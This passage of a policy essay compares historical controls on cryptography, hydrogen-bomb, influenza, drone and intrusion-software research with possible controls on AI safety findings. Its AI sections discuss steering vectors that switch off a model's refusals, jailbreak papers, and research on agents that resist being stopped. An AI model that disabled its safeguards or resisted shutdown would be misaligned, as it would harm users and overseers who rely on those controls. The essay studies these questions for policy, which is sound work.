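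### What the government's lawyers thought

Meyer's reading of the law had a serious weakness, which the Justice Department had privately identified by May 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* found that requiring a licence to disclose privately developed cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional "prior restraint" (a rule that makes people get permission before they speak), mainly because the requirement lacked safeguards. The lawyers thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and proper procedures.

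The opinion didn't bind any court, and Inman disagreed with it. Researchers also didn't learn of it for nearly two years, until Congress made it public in 1980.

The State Department later drafted a narrower rule. In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* concluded that the government could require a licence from an exporter who had arranged to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology, but that even the new rule could be unconstitutional in some applications. Today's ITAR keeps a similar distinction between providing a defence service to a particular foreign customer and publishing a paper.

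### Sending papers to the NSA

Inman asked an internal panel what to do about public cryptography, and it told him he could do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary means. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, he first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when private citizens produce it. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

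That left voluntary limits on publication, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of the outside members sought a security clearance, so they had to assume that publication could sometimes endanger the country.

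In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group rejected compulsory review and recommended a voluntary scheme, under which authors would not have to submit their papers or follow the outcome of a review. An author who took part would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who objected could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

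Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. That fear was reasonable. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982), a television broadcast, reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraints if they did not restrain themselves.

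The NSA asked for changes to few of the papers it reviewed. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982, of which the NSA thought two had implications for national security, and both cases were resolved to the satisfaction of everyone involved. Landau gives 35 papers for the same period, also with changes requested in two. The difference may come from counting at different dates. By 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers. The NSA would then say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request.

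By Wallerstein's figures, the NSA objected to about 4 percent of the papers submitted. That was a small burden on the researchers who took part, but the figure leaves out papers that nobody submitted and projects that nobody started. Some computer scientists told Landau that even voluntary submission had a chilling effect. It is also hard to tell what the country gained, because Diffie–Hellman and RSA were public before the scheme began. The NSA did get an early look at outside research, which Landau suggests was a good reason for it to keep relations friendly.

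The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published, because its reviewers read manuscripts at the same time as the journals did. Inman recalled that the scheme instead "fell apart" after about a decade because there were so many new uses for cryptography.

### Controlling the money

Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence the field. It had been reviewing cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), and its reviewers, who were among the best cryptographers in the world, had approved the one that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. The NSA complains in its own history that the proposal's wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

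In 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his next proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. He feared that the NSA would classify his work, and he protested. The NSF gave him the grant that December, on the condition that he show it any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest got his money in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on new wording.

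### When the paper became a program

By the early 1990s anyone with a home computer could run strong encryption, so the dispute moved from articles to programs. The ITAR still listed encryption software as a munition.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Other people put it on the Internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without charging him or explaining why, so the case did not settle any legal question.

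MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, which could legally leave the country. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into a working program.

The State Department had already treated code on paper and code on disk differently. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which has source code printed at the back. The department said the book was in the public domain and outside its control. When Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, the department said he needed a licence. The disk stored each program in its own file, ready for a computer to process.

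Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that the arms-export statute barred courts from reviewing the decision to list the disk as a munition. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but still upheld the control because he thought its purpose was to keep foreigners from encrypting their messages, not to suppress Karn's ideas. Karn appealed, and argument was set for January 10, 1997, but the rules changed first. The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to consider the new rules, and the case ended without a final appellate decision on the First Amendment.

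In November 1996, President Clinton ordered most commercial encryption moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. He stated in the order that encryption software needed control because of its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it might also convey. Printed code could still be exported without a licence, but the same code in electronic form generally needed one for any country except Canada.

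### Bernstein's three victories

As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a short program called Snuffle. The government did not control hash functions, which reduce any message to a short fingerprint, but Snuffle turned one into an encryption system. Bernstein wanted to publish the program with a paper explaining it. In 1993 the State Department told him that everything he had submitted, including the paper, was a defence article. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department said it had never meant to restrict the paper.

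Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Daniel Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. That December she held that the ITAR's licensing system for encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government replaced the rules with Commerce Department regulations within weeks, and in August 1997 she held that those were also an unconstitutional prior restraint.

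In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to export it amounts to requiring a licence to speak. It also found that the licensing system lacked the protections that courts require of any censor, such as a firm deadline for a decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. The panel called its holding narrow. It covered source code and did not decide whether object code is speech. The dissenting judge thought that even source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

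The panel's opinion was in force for less than five months, though people still cite it as if it settled the law. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. Before the rehearing took place, the government relaxed its rules, and the judges sent the case back. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 the trial court dismissed his case because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

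### Junger and the weaker rule that survived

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but needed a licence to export the same chapter electronically.

A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that source code is mostly functional and only occasionally expressive. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed the ruling. It held that source code is an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" and that the First Amendment protects it.

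This holding still stands, and it is the best appellate support for the claim that the encryption cases helped establish that, in EFF's words, "code is speech". But the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export rules. It said that because code is also functional, judges should apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. It sent the case back for the lower court to apply this test to the relaxed rules, and no court ever decided whether they passed.

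A later case showed that the government can win under that test. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting or linking to it because of what the program did. That case was about copyright, but its reasoning would help a government that wanted to restrict code for disabling an AI model's safeguards.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether requiring an export licence for code violates the First Amendment, and there is legal support for either answer. If the government tried to license ordinary scientific papers, it would face strong precedents against prior restraint and the 1978 advice of its own lawyers.

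### Why the government gave way

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell most encryption products, with keys of any length, to private customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could post freely available encryption source code online if they notified the government. The EAR still has some special rules for published encryption software.

The timing gives some support to the explanation researchers like best, that litigation forced the change. The White House announced it in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit, and the concession on published source code gave litigants such as Bernstein and Junger most of what they wanted. But the government had already won against Karn and had a fair chance of winning the Bernstein rehearing. Even if it had lost, it might not have had to relax controls on commercial products, which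 mattered far more to its intelligence agencies than a student's program.

Foreign supply made the controls harder to justify. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. But the number of products is weak evidence of how many people used them. Americans made the leading web browsers and operating systems, so limits on American exports could still weaken the encryption most foreigners had.

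That dominance also gave the software industry a strong reason to fight the controls, because its foreign customers wanted security as good as Americans had. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and Congress might have acted if the administration had not.

The Internet strengthened all these pressures. It carried PGP abroad and gave ordinary people a reason to want encryption, because they were starting to send credit card numbers to online shops. Inman recalled that in the 1970s the main buyers of encryption outside government had been drug dealers.

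Commercial pressure was probably the main cause of the liberalisation, because foreign supply made the industry's argument hard to rebut. The lawsuits may have affected the timing and the treatment of published code. This judgement rests on the order of events, as officials had reasons to change course before any appeals court ruled against them.

### Weaker locks, and what they cost later

Officials had limited the strength of encryption by capping the length of its keys. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for mass-market exports in the early 1990s, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a researcher in France used spare computers to break the 40-bit encryption in an exported version of Netscape, the leading browser, in eight days.

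The NSA had also weakened encryption inside the United States. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which was adopted in 1977 and protected banks and businesses. Citing declassified documents, Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. In a 1979 speech, Inman called the accusation that the agency tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false".

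In 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, a 48-bit key would have taken about 13 minutes to find and a 64-bit key more than a year and a half. The short key came from an encryption standard rather than an export control, but the NSA's aim was similar. Inman later said the agency had wanted encryption good enough to stop a company's competitors but not a determined government.

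The export limits weakened web security long after the government lifted them. Software makers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into web servers and browsers, and many never took it out. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone between a user and a website tricks both into using the old encryption. FREAK required breaking a 512-bit RSA key, which by then took less than a day and about $100 of rented computing. Logjam exploited the export-grade form of the method Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, and about 8 percent of the million most popular secure websites were vulnerable to it.

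The policy was meant to weaken foreigners' security, but it also left Americans using American websites at risk fifteen years after it had ended. Careless engineering was also a cause, since companies could have removed the old options in 2000. There is little public evidence that criminals used either attack widely.

It is harder to establish whether the controls delayed the spread of encryption. A 1981 report for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, predicted that strong encryption would add almost nothing to the cost of hardware within five to ten years, and that leaving policy unchanged would bring losses and missed opportunities. But Inman recalled that "there was no demand" outside governments for many years, and that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had feared. He took this to mean the danger had been smaller than he thought. It could also mean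 the controls worked, because people rarely use encryption that isn't already in the products they buy.

Inman changed his mind about priorities. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked what he would do differently, Inman said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect private and government information. He was thinking of the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter.

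### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cryptography and steering are most alike in that both can be exported as a short description. The Diffie–Hellman method takes a few lines to write down, as do the four steps for making a steering vector, and anyone who understands either can rebuild the tool.

In both fields, a small technical change can also change whether research is legally controlled. Snuffle turned an uncontrolled hash function into a controlled encryption system, and reversing the sign of Davaripour's shutdown vector would be an even smaller change. Davida complained that computer scientists can't separate theory from application, and the complaint applies at least as well to interpretability.

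A paper explaining how a steering vector affects refusals is much like Schneier's printed textbook, and a finished vector is much like Karn's disk. In the 1990s the government could control only the disk, and people abroad could get round that control by scanning the code in the book, which took some time. With an open-weight model, they could reproduce the vector using the paper and a graphics card.

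The first large difference is that strong encryption protects whoever uses it, while a vector that switches off a model's refusals removes a protection. The vector's closest equivalent in cryptography is a tool for breaking codes. The government objected to strong encryption because it also protected people the NSA wanted to spy on, but the economic argument that businesses everywhere needed better security won in 2000. That argument supports publishing ways to monitor models and resist jailbreaks much more than it supports publishing a file that defeats a safeguard.

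Cryptographers publish attacks, and their field is stronger for it. Before the U.S. government chose a Belgian design to replace the Data Encryption Standard in 2000, it let researchers around the world attack the candidates. But cryptographers had sound designs to move to, while AI developers may learn from a published jailbreak that a safeguard is weak without knowing how to build a strong one.

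An encryption program works on any computer, whereas a steering vector depends on a particular model. Governments and companies can therefore protect the weights of a closed model and leave the research alone, which they could never do with PGP. They do not have this option with open-weight models. The NSA had a related problem around 1980, when some of the coding machines in use dated from soon after the Second World War and new theory could expose their weaknesses. But the NSA could replace its own machines, while nobody can replace the copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

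Steering software is also harder to recognise than encryption software. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI systems have no distinct software or hardware component that a government could restrict without hindering ordinary computing, and that what they learn from data sets them apart. Steering vectors support this point, since most of the code for making one does averaging and subtraction. The vector itself would be easier to single out because it comes from what one model has learned.

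Voluntary review would be much harder to repeat. Wallerstein thought the NSA's scheme depended on features that other fields lacked. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. They published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused problems. The NSA also used cryptography every day, and Inman told Congress in 1980 that the public researchers had not yet found anything the government didn't already know. The NSA's reviewers could therefore compare a manuscript with secret systems and see what it threatened.

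AI research is a much larger field than cryptography was during the disputes, and much of the expertise is in the companies. A government reviewer would often need a company's help to judge whether a finding threatened that company's model, and the company might prefer that the paper not be published.

Commercial pressure could also favor controls. Software companies fought the encryption controls because they wanted to sell encryption products abroad. AI companies sell access to models, not steering vectors, and may prefer to keep their best techniques private. They would resist a rule that stopped foreign staff from working, as they did in 2026, but might not mind one that kept a competitor or a university from publishing.

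Research on persistence has no good counterpart in cryptography. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' finding about agents whose official route is blocked is general theory, so legally it resembles the 1977 papers, for which the government's own lawyers thought it could not require licenses. But the possible harm is quite different, because an agent that resists being stopped takes actions itself, whereas encryption hides what people do. Inman found that the danger from cryptography had been smaller than he feared. This is weak evidence about agents because of that difference, and also because he attributed it to slow adoption, while companies are adopting agents quickly.

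The speech argument would be weaker for a vector than it was for Snuffle. The judges who protected source code reasoned that programmers read it to learn from one another, and hardly anyone reads a vector for that purpose. But the Ninth Circuit panel also objected that officials could delay as long as they liked and had no clear standard to follow. Lawyers would surely raise that objection again if the government tried to require a license for the paper or source code released with the vector.

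## What happened when other research was controlled

Cryptography was unusually hard to control because anyone with a computer could use what researchers published. Governments have also tried to control research on hydrogen bombs, influenza, military drones and breaking into computers. They had a better chance with the first three because using that research took much more than a computer.

### The hydrogen bomb article

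In February 1979, Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He was a freelance writer with an economics degree and no security clearance. He had read published sources, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and questioned the staff. He wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons. His editors sent the draft to the department and asked it to check the technical details.

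Officials replied that much of the article was "Restricted Data", a category that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, unless the government has removed it from the category. The government held that the Act applied even to facts a private citizen had worked out alone, an idea known as "born secret". The Act is much stricter than export law, because it also stops Americans from sharing such information with each other and has no exclusion for research meant for publication. The department offered to help rewrite the technical passages, but the editors refused and the government sued.

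Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked the article on March 9 and granted a longer injunction on March 26. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked something basic about chain reactions. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

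Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the mistake could be corrected later, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. Supporters of legal control make a similar argument when they point out that nobody can undo a publication. The argument can justify stopping almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough, so it needs an estimate of how likely the harm is. Warren had only conflicting written statements from experts, and he declined to appoint a panel of experts as witnesses for the court. He offered to have five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, look for an agreement on what to cut, but the mediation never happened.

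In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports containing the bomb's key ideas, and the reports had been on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Warren refused. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he held that the mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, though he admitted that he could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read them. He thought newspaper articles on the subject contained only scattered speculation, whereas Morland had put everything together accurately.

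On September 16 another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had not seen Morland's article, but his letter included a diagram and a list of the bomb's key parts. The Justice Department announced the next day that it would drop its case. The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) quotes a department spokesman as saying that the letter had exposed the three "critical concepts" the government was trying to protect. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, about six months late. No appeals court ever ruled on the injunction.

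Meanwhile, the physicists Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder had been arguing by letter about whether the secret was worth keeping. Morland later published their letters as *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (2002). Kidder, a weapons designer who supported the magazine, pointed out that a Soviet physicist had publicly described the central idea in 1976 as part of research on fusion energy. He thought any country able to build an ordinary atomic bomb could have a few physicists search the literature, and that they would certainly work out the rest.

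Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who supported the government, replied that France had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, yet needed ten years (in fact closer to eight) after its first atomic bomb to test one. He was less worried about Germany or Japan than about countries such as Argentina and South Africa, whose scientists might not find the main idea on their own. Kidder answered that the French delay could have had other causes. He thought the real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was the supply of bomb-grade uranium and plutonium. Bethe accepted that building a hydrogen bomb was a major undertaking, but still wanted secrecy as a first line of defence.

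Kidder's best argument was that readers would normally have had no way of knowing whether an amateur had described the bomb correctly, but because of the lawsuit, government experts had now sworn that he had. Bethe agreed that the publicity might encourage other countries, but asked whether officials should therefore let people publish any military secret. Kidder would have protected secrets that were both important and really secret. The same difficulty would arise with AI if officials denied a licence for a paper on disabling a model's refusals. If the denial became known, they would be telling everyone that the method probably works.

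The injunction seems to have achieved very little. It delayed the magazine's article by six months, led to a long legal fight, and set an uncomfortable precedent for other publishers. There is no good evidence that the delay kept any country from building a hydrogen bomb, or that the article later helped one to do so.

The case is a limited guide to AI for two main reasons. Congress had passed a special law for nuclear information, and no such law exists for AI. Morland's readers also had no plutonium, whereas people who want to steer an open-weight model can download it. A closed model's secret weights are roughly equivalent to the plutonium, because outsiders cannot get them.

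Some AI research has a physical bottleneck. Scher notes that many ideas for better models do well in small experiments but fail in large ones, so people trying to improve the leading models need a lot of chips to test their ideas.

### The influenza papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

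In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the authors and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods and the specific mutations. The board could only make a request. It wanted the journals to publish the general findings, with the details shared separately with people who had a good reason to see them. AI researchers do something similar when they publish a paper but withhold the steering vectors.

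Nobody had a system for deciding who should get the details or for sending them securely. The recipients would have had to include health laboratories in the countries where the virus was circulating. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and heard more about their value for tracking the virus. It then reversed its earlier position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

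The European Union's export rules covered H5N1 and the technology for developing or producing it, and *Science* is an American journal. In March 2012 the Dutch health minister said Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the EU, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, from CIDRAP News at the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Dutch officials saw no legal way to stop the paper other than the export rules.

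Fouchier argued that the European exemptions for basic research and public information covered his H5N1 paper. In CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he said his team would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript". Within weeks, he applied for one under protest. If he had published without a permit, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, granted the licence on April 27, and *Science* published the paper in June.

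Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), a hostile commentary, describes the court's reasoning. The judges decided that making the virus airborne was a "practical aim", so the work was not basic research. They also decided that the researchers had combined public techniques to get a new result, so the public-information exemption did not apply.

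Under this reasoning, few experiments would qualify for either exemption, since most use known techniques to produce something new. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the ruling meant similar Dutch H5N1 studies would also need permits.

In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The court did not decide whether publishing a paper can require an export licence. Getting an answer would probably require somebody to be refused a licence, or to publish without one and risk prosecution.

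The controls delayed publication of the detailed methods by a few months. The American board's request held up both H5N1 papers from December to March, and the Dutch procedure probably delayed Fouchier's by a few more weeks. Kawaoka's paper came out in early May while Fouchier's was still waiting, according to *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017), a reposted news report. The delay didn't affect Fouchier's main finding, which he had already announced at a conference in September 2011.

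The virologists themselves held up new research for longer. In January 2012 they agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. This is some of the best evidence that voluntary restraint can work, although there were few laboratories to persuade and they were under worldwide scrutiny. From 2014 to 2017 the US government also stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and two related threats. The funding pause initially covered some projects that officials later allowed to continue.

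The American advisers understood the science but could not give orders. Bleker, who had the legal power, was a politician responsible for farming and trade. AI has the same problem, since BIS holds the licensing power but most of the experts work elsewhere.

The influenza case is more relevant to publishing a technique than to publishing general theory, because it concerned specific mutations in a virus that was already named on a control list. Even with the full paper, a reader needed a suitable virus, a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of skill to reproduce the work.

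### The professor and the drone

John Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing unpublished data from a military project. Nobody had stopped him from publishing anything.

In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company in Tennessee, to develop devices that would use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of military drones. Roth was a minority owner of the company, which one of his former students helped run, and he worked on the project as a consultant. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second phase was subject to export controls. The contract and subcontract also barred foreign nationals from working on the project.

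Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate students as assistants, one an American and the other a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. The company objected, so he and the company agreed that Dai would work at the university without seeing the controlled data. Despite this agreement, Dai began receiving the weekly technical reports. Roth later wanted to replace Dai with an Iranian student, who had already had access to the test equipment.

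The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, then looked into the project. Roth told her that its subject was already public. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. In May 2006 he took a printed weekly report, a flash drive containing project reports, and a laptop holding a related DARPA proposal that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

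The FBI and the Air Force began a joint investigation that same month, according to Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*. A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of illegal export. He was 72 when he was sentenced, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not military because the team planned to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first. The court rejected this argument because the project's final aim was a military drone, and the ITAR covers every stage of such work. As in Karn's case, the judges could not review what the government had put on the Munitions List.

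The argument about stages matters for AI research with military funding. In a restricted Pentagon project on how drones misread images, for example, researchers might spend the first year testing ordinary pictures of cats and buses, but any results needed for the drone could be controlled from the start.

Researchers who break the rules by honest mistake are less likely to go to prison. The judge at Roth's trial told jurors that they could not convict him for carelessness, or if he sincerely believed his conduct was lawful. The Sixth Circuit held that prosecutors had to show that Roth knew he was acting unlawfully, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. Roth had signed the contract and ignored a direct warning, so his case is little guide to how courts would treat researchers who misread the rules in good faith. Those researchers could still face civil fines.

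It is unclear whether the controls kept any useful knowledge from China or Iran. The opinion contains no finding that either government learned anything, and the law did not require one. Roth was the main person punished, but universities also learned from the case to check who works on defence contracts, and they still use it in compliance training. The checks and training take up other researchers' time, and probably make some of them unwilling to take foreign students onto projects that would be legal.

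Of the four cases, this is the one where the law most clearly succeeded in assigning responsibility. The Air Force had said in advance what was restricted, the people involved had agreed to the restrictions, and a trained officer at the university had given the right answer. If BIS introduced a control on safety findings halfway through a project, the control would have none of these advantages.

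### Spyware and the people who find flaws

The closest parallel to AI safety research comes from computer security. In the early 2010s, activists and researchers found that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The best known were Gamma Group, which sold FinFisher, and Hacking Team of Milan. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the export of such tools.

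They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and which then does one of two things:

- takes data from the device or changes data on it;
- changes how a program normally runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The drafters left intrusion software itself uncontrolled so that a traveller with an infected laptop would not be exporting a controlled item. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop intrusion software.

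The control on technology threatened people who look for flaws in order to fix them. To convince a software maker that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to show how an attacker could use it to take over a machine. A working demonstration is called an exploit, and many exploits fit the definition of intrusion software, so an explanation of how to write one could be controlled technology. The exclusion for published information helped little, because researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it.

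In May 2015 BIS proposed a rule to put the agreement into American law. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS would generally have refused licences for products that used "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. BIS received almost 300 comments, many critical. Google estimated that it would need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff discuss flaws with colleagues and outside researchers all over the world. It argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug so that someone can fix it.

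BIS never put that proposal into force, but other members of the arrangement had already adopted the controls. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Tokyo that rewards people for finding flaws in phones, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version. A British student removed exploits from his published dissertation, partly because of the arrangement and partly because of his university's ethics rules. These examples show researchers holding back work that the drafters had not meant to stop, though two cases can't measure the total damage.

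The United States asked the other members to renegotiate in 2016 and got most of what it wanted in December 2017. Katie Moussouris, who later read Amazon's report on Fable, was one of the technical experts who advised the American delegation. The members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to two activities:

- "vulnerability disclosure", which means identifying a flaw, or reporting it to or analysing it with the people responsible for fixing it;
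- "cyber incident response", which means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 and put it into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It requires licences for the listed tools but includes a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception covers most countries but not Iran or North Korea, and it has tighter limits for buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Companies lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission.

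Little evidence suggests that the controls slowed the spread of knowledge about how to break into computers. The controls did give governments some influence over companies that sold finished spyware, when governments chose to use it. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it the following year, after a leak exposed the company's customers. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware later turned up on the phones of journalists and activists. The United States put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021.

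The first draft went wrong because diplomats and licensing officials wrote it with too little help from the people who find and fix flaws. Those people spent four years getting it changed. A mistake in a rule on AI research could do more harm in four years, because developers would release several generations of models before anyone corrected it.

The 2017 exemptions are also the most useful precedent for anyone who wants to control some AI findings. They depend on why someone shares the information and who receives it, so officials don't have to decide whether a technique is good or bad in itself. A similar exemption could let a researcher explain to a company's foreign engineers how to switch off their model's refusals, as long as the engineers were going to fix the weakness.

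Such an exemption would work less well for open-weight models, because nobody is responsible for fixing the copies that people have already downloaded. It also would not cover a researcher who explained the weakness to a foreign colleague out of scientific interest. They would have to rely on their intention to publish.

### How the cases compare

Controlling knowledge can delay its spread for longer when few other people could make the same discovery. If using the knowledge also requires scarce materials, a leak does less harm, and governments can guard the materials more easily than the idea. The table compares the four cases on these points and adds two kinds of steering research.

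| Case | How specific the knowledge was | Physical materials or other inputs needed | How easily others could rediscover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article | The main design ideas, without full engineering details | Bomb-grade uranium or plutonium, a large industry and test sites | Hard for some countries, but a hobbyist worked out much of it from public sources |
| Influenza papers | Particular mutations and laboratory methods | A suitable virus, a secure laboratory and test animals | Fairly easy for specialists; a second team got a similar result at about the same time |
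| Roth's drone data | Measurements and designs from one military project | Plasma devices, test equipment and aircraft | Possible for a competent team that paid for its own tests; the general science was already public |
| Intrusion software | Anything from a general technique to an exploit for one version of a program | A computer and a copy of the target software | Varies; some flaws stay hidden for years, while several people find others within months |
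| Steering method for open-weight models | A general procedure | A graphics card and a free download | Easy |
| Steering vector for a closed model | Numbers that work in one model | The model's secret weights | Very hard for anyone without the weights |

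## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A paper on how jailbreaks get past a model's refusals can help defenders as well as attackers, because its readers include people who train models and can change them. Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb was of little use to defenders, since nobody could have used his description to protect a city.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether publishing research does more harm than good. They wrote after the argument over GPT-2's release, in which AI researchers borrowed many ideas from computer security. Richard Socher of Salesforce, for instance, released his team's language model in full, arguing that people need access to such tools to guard against their misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, but they doubted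 that the same was true of AI research and thought the field was assuming it without checking.

Their comparison covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

### What the balance depends on

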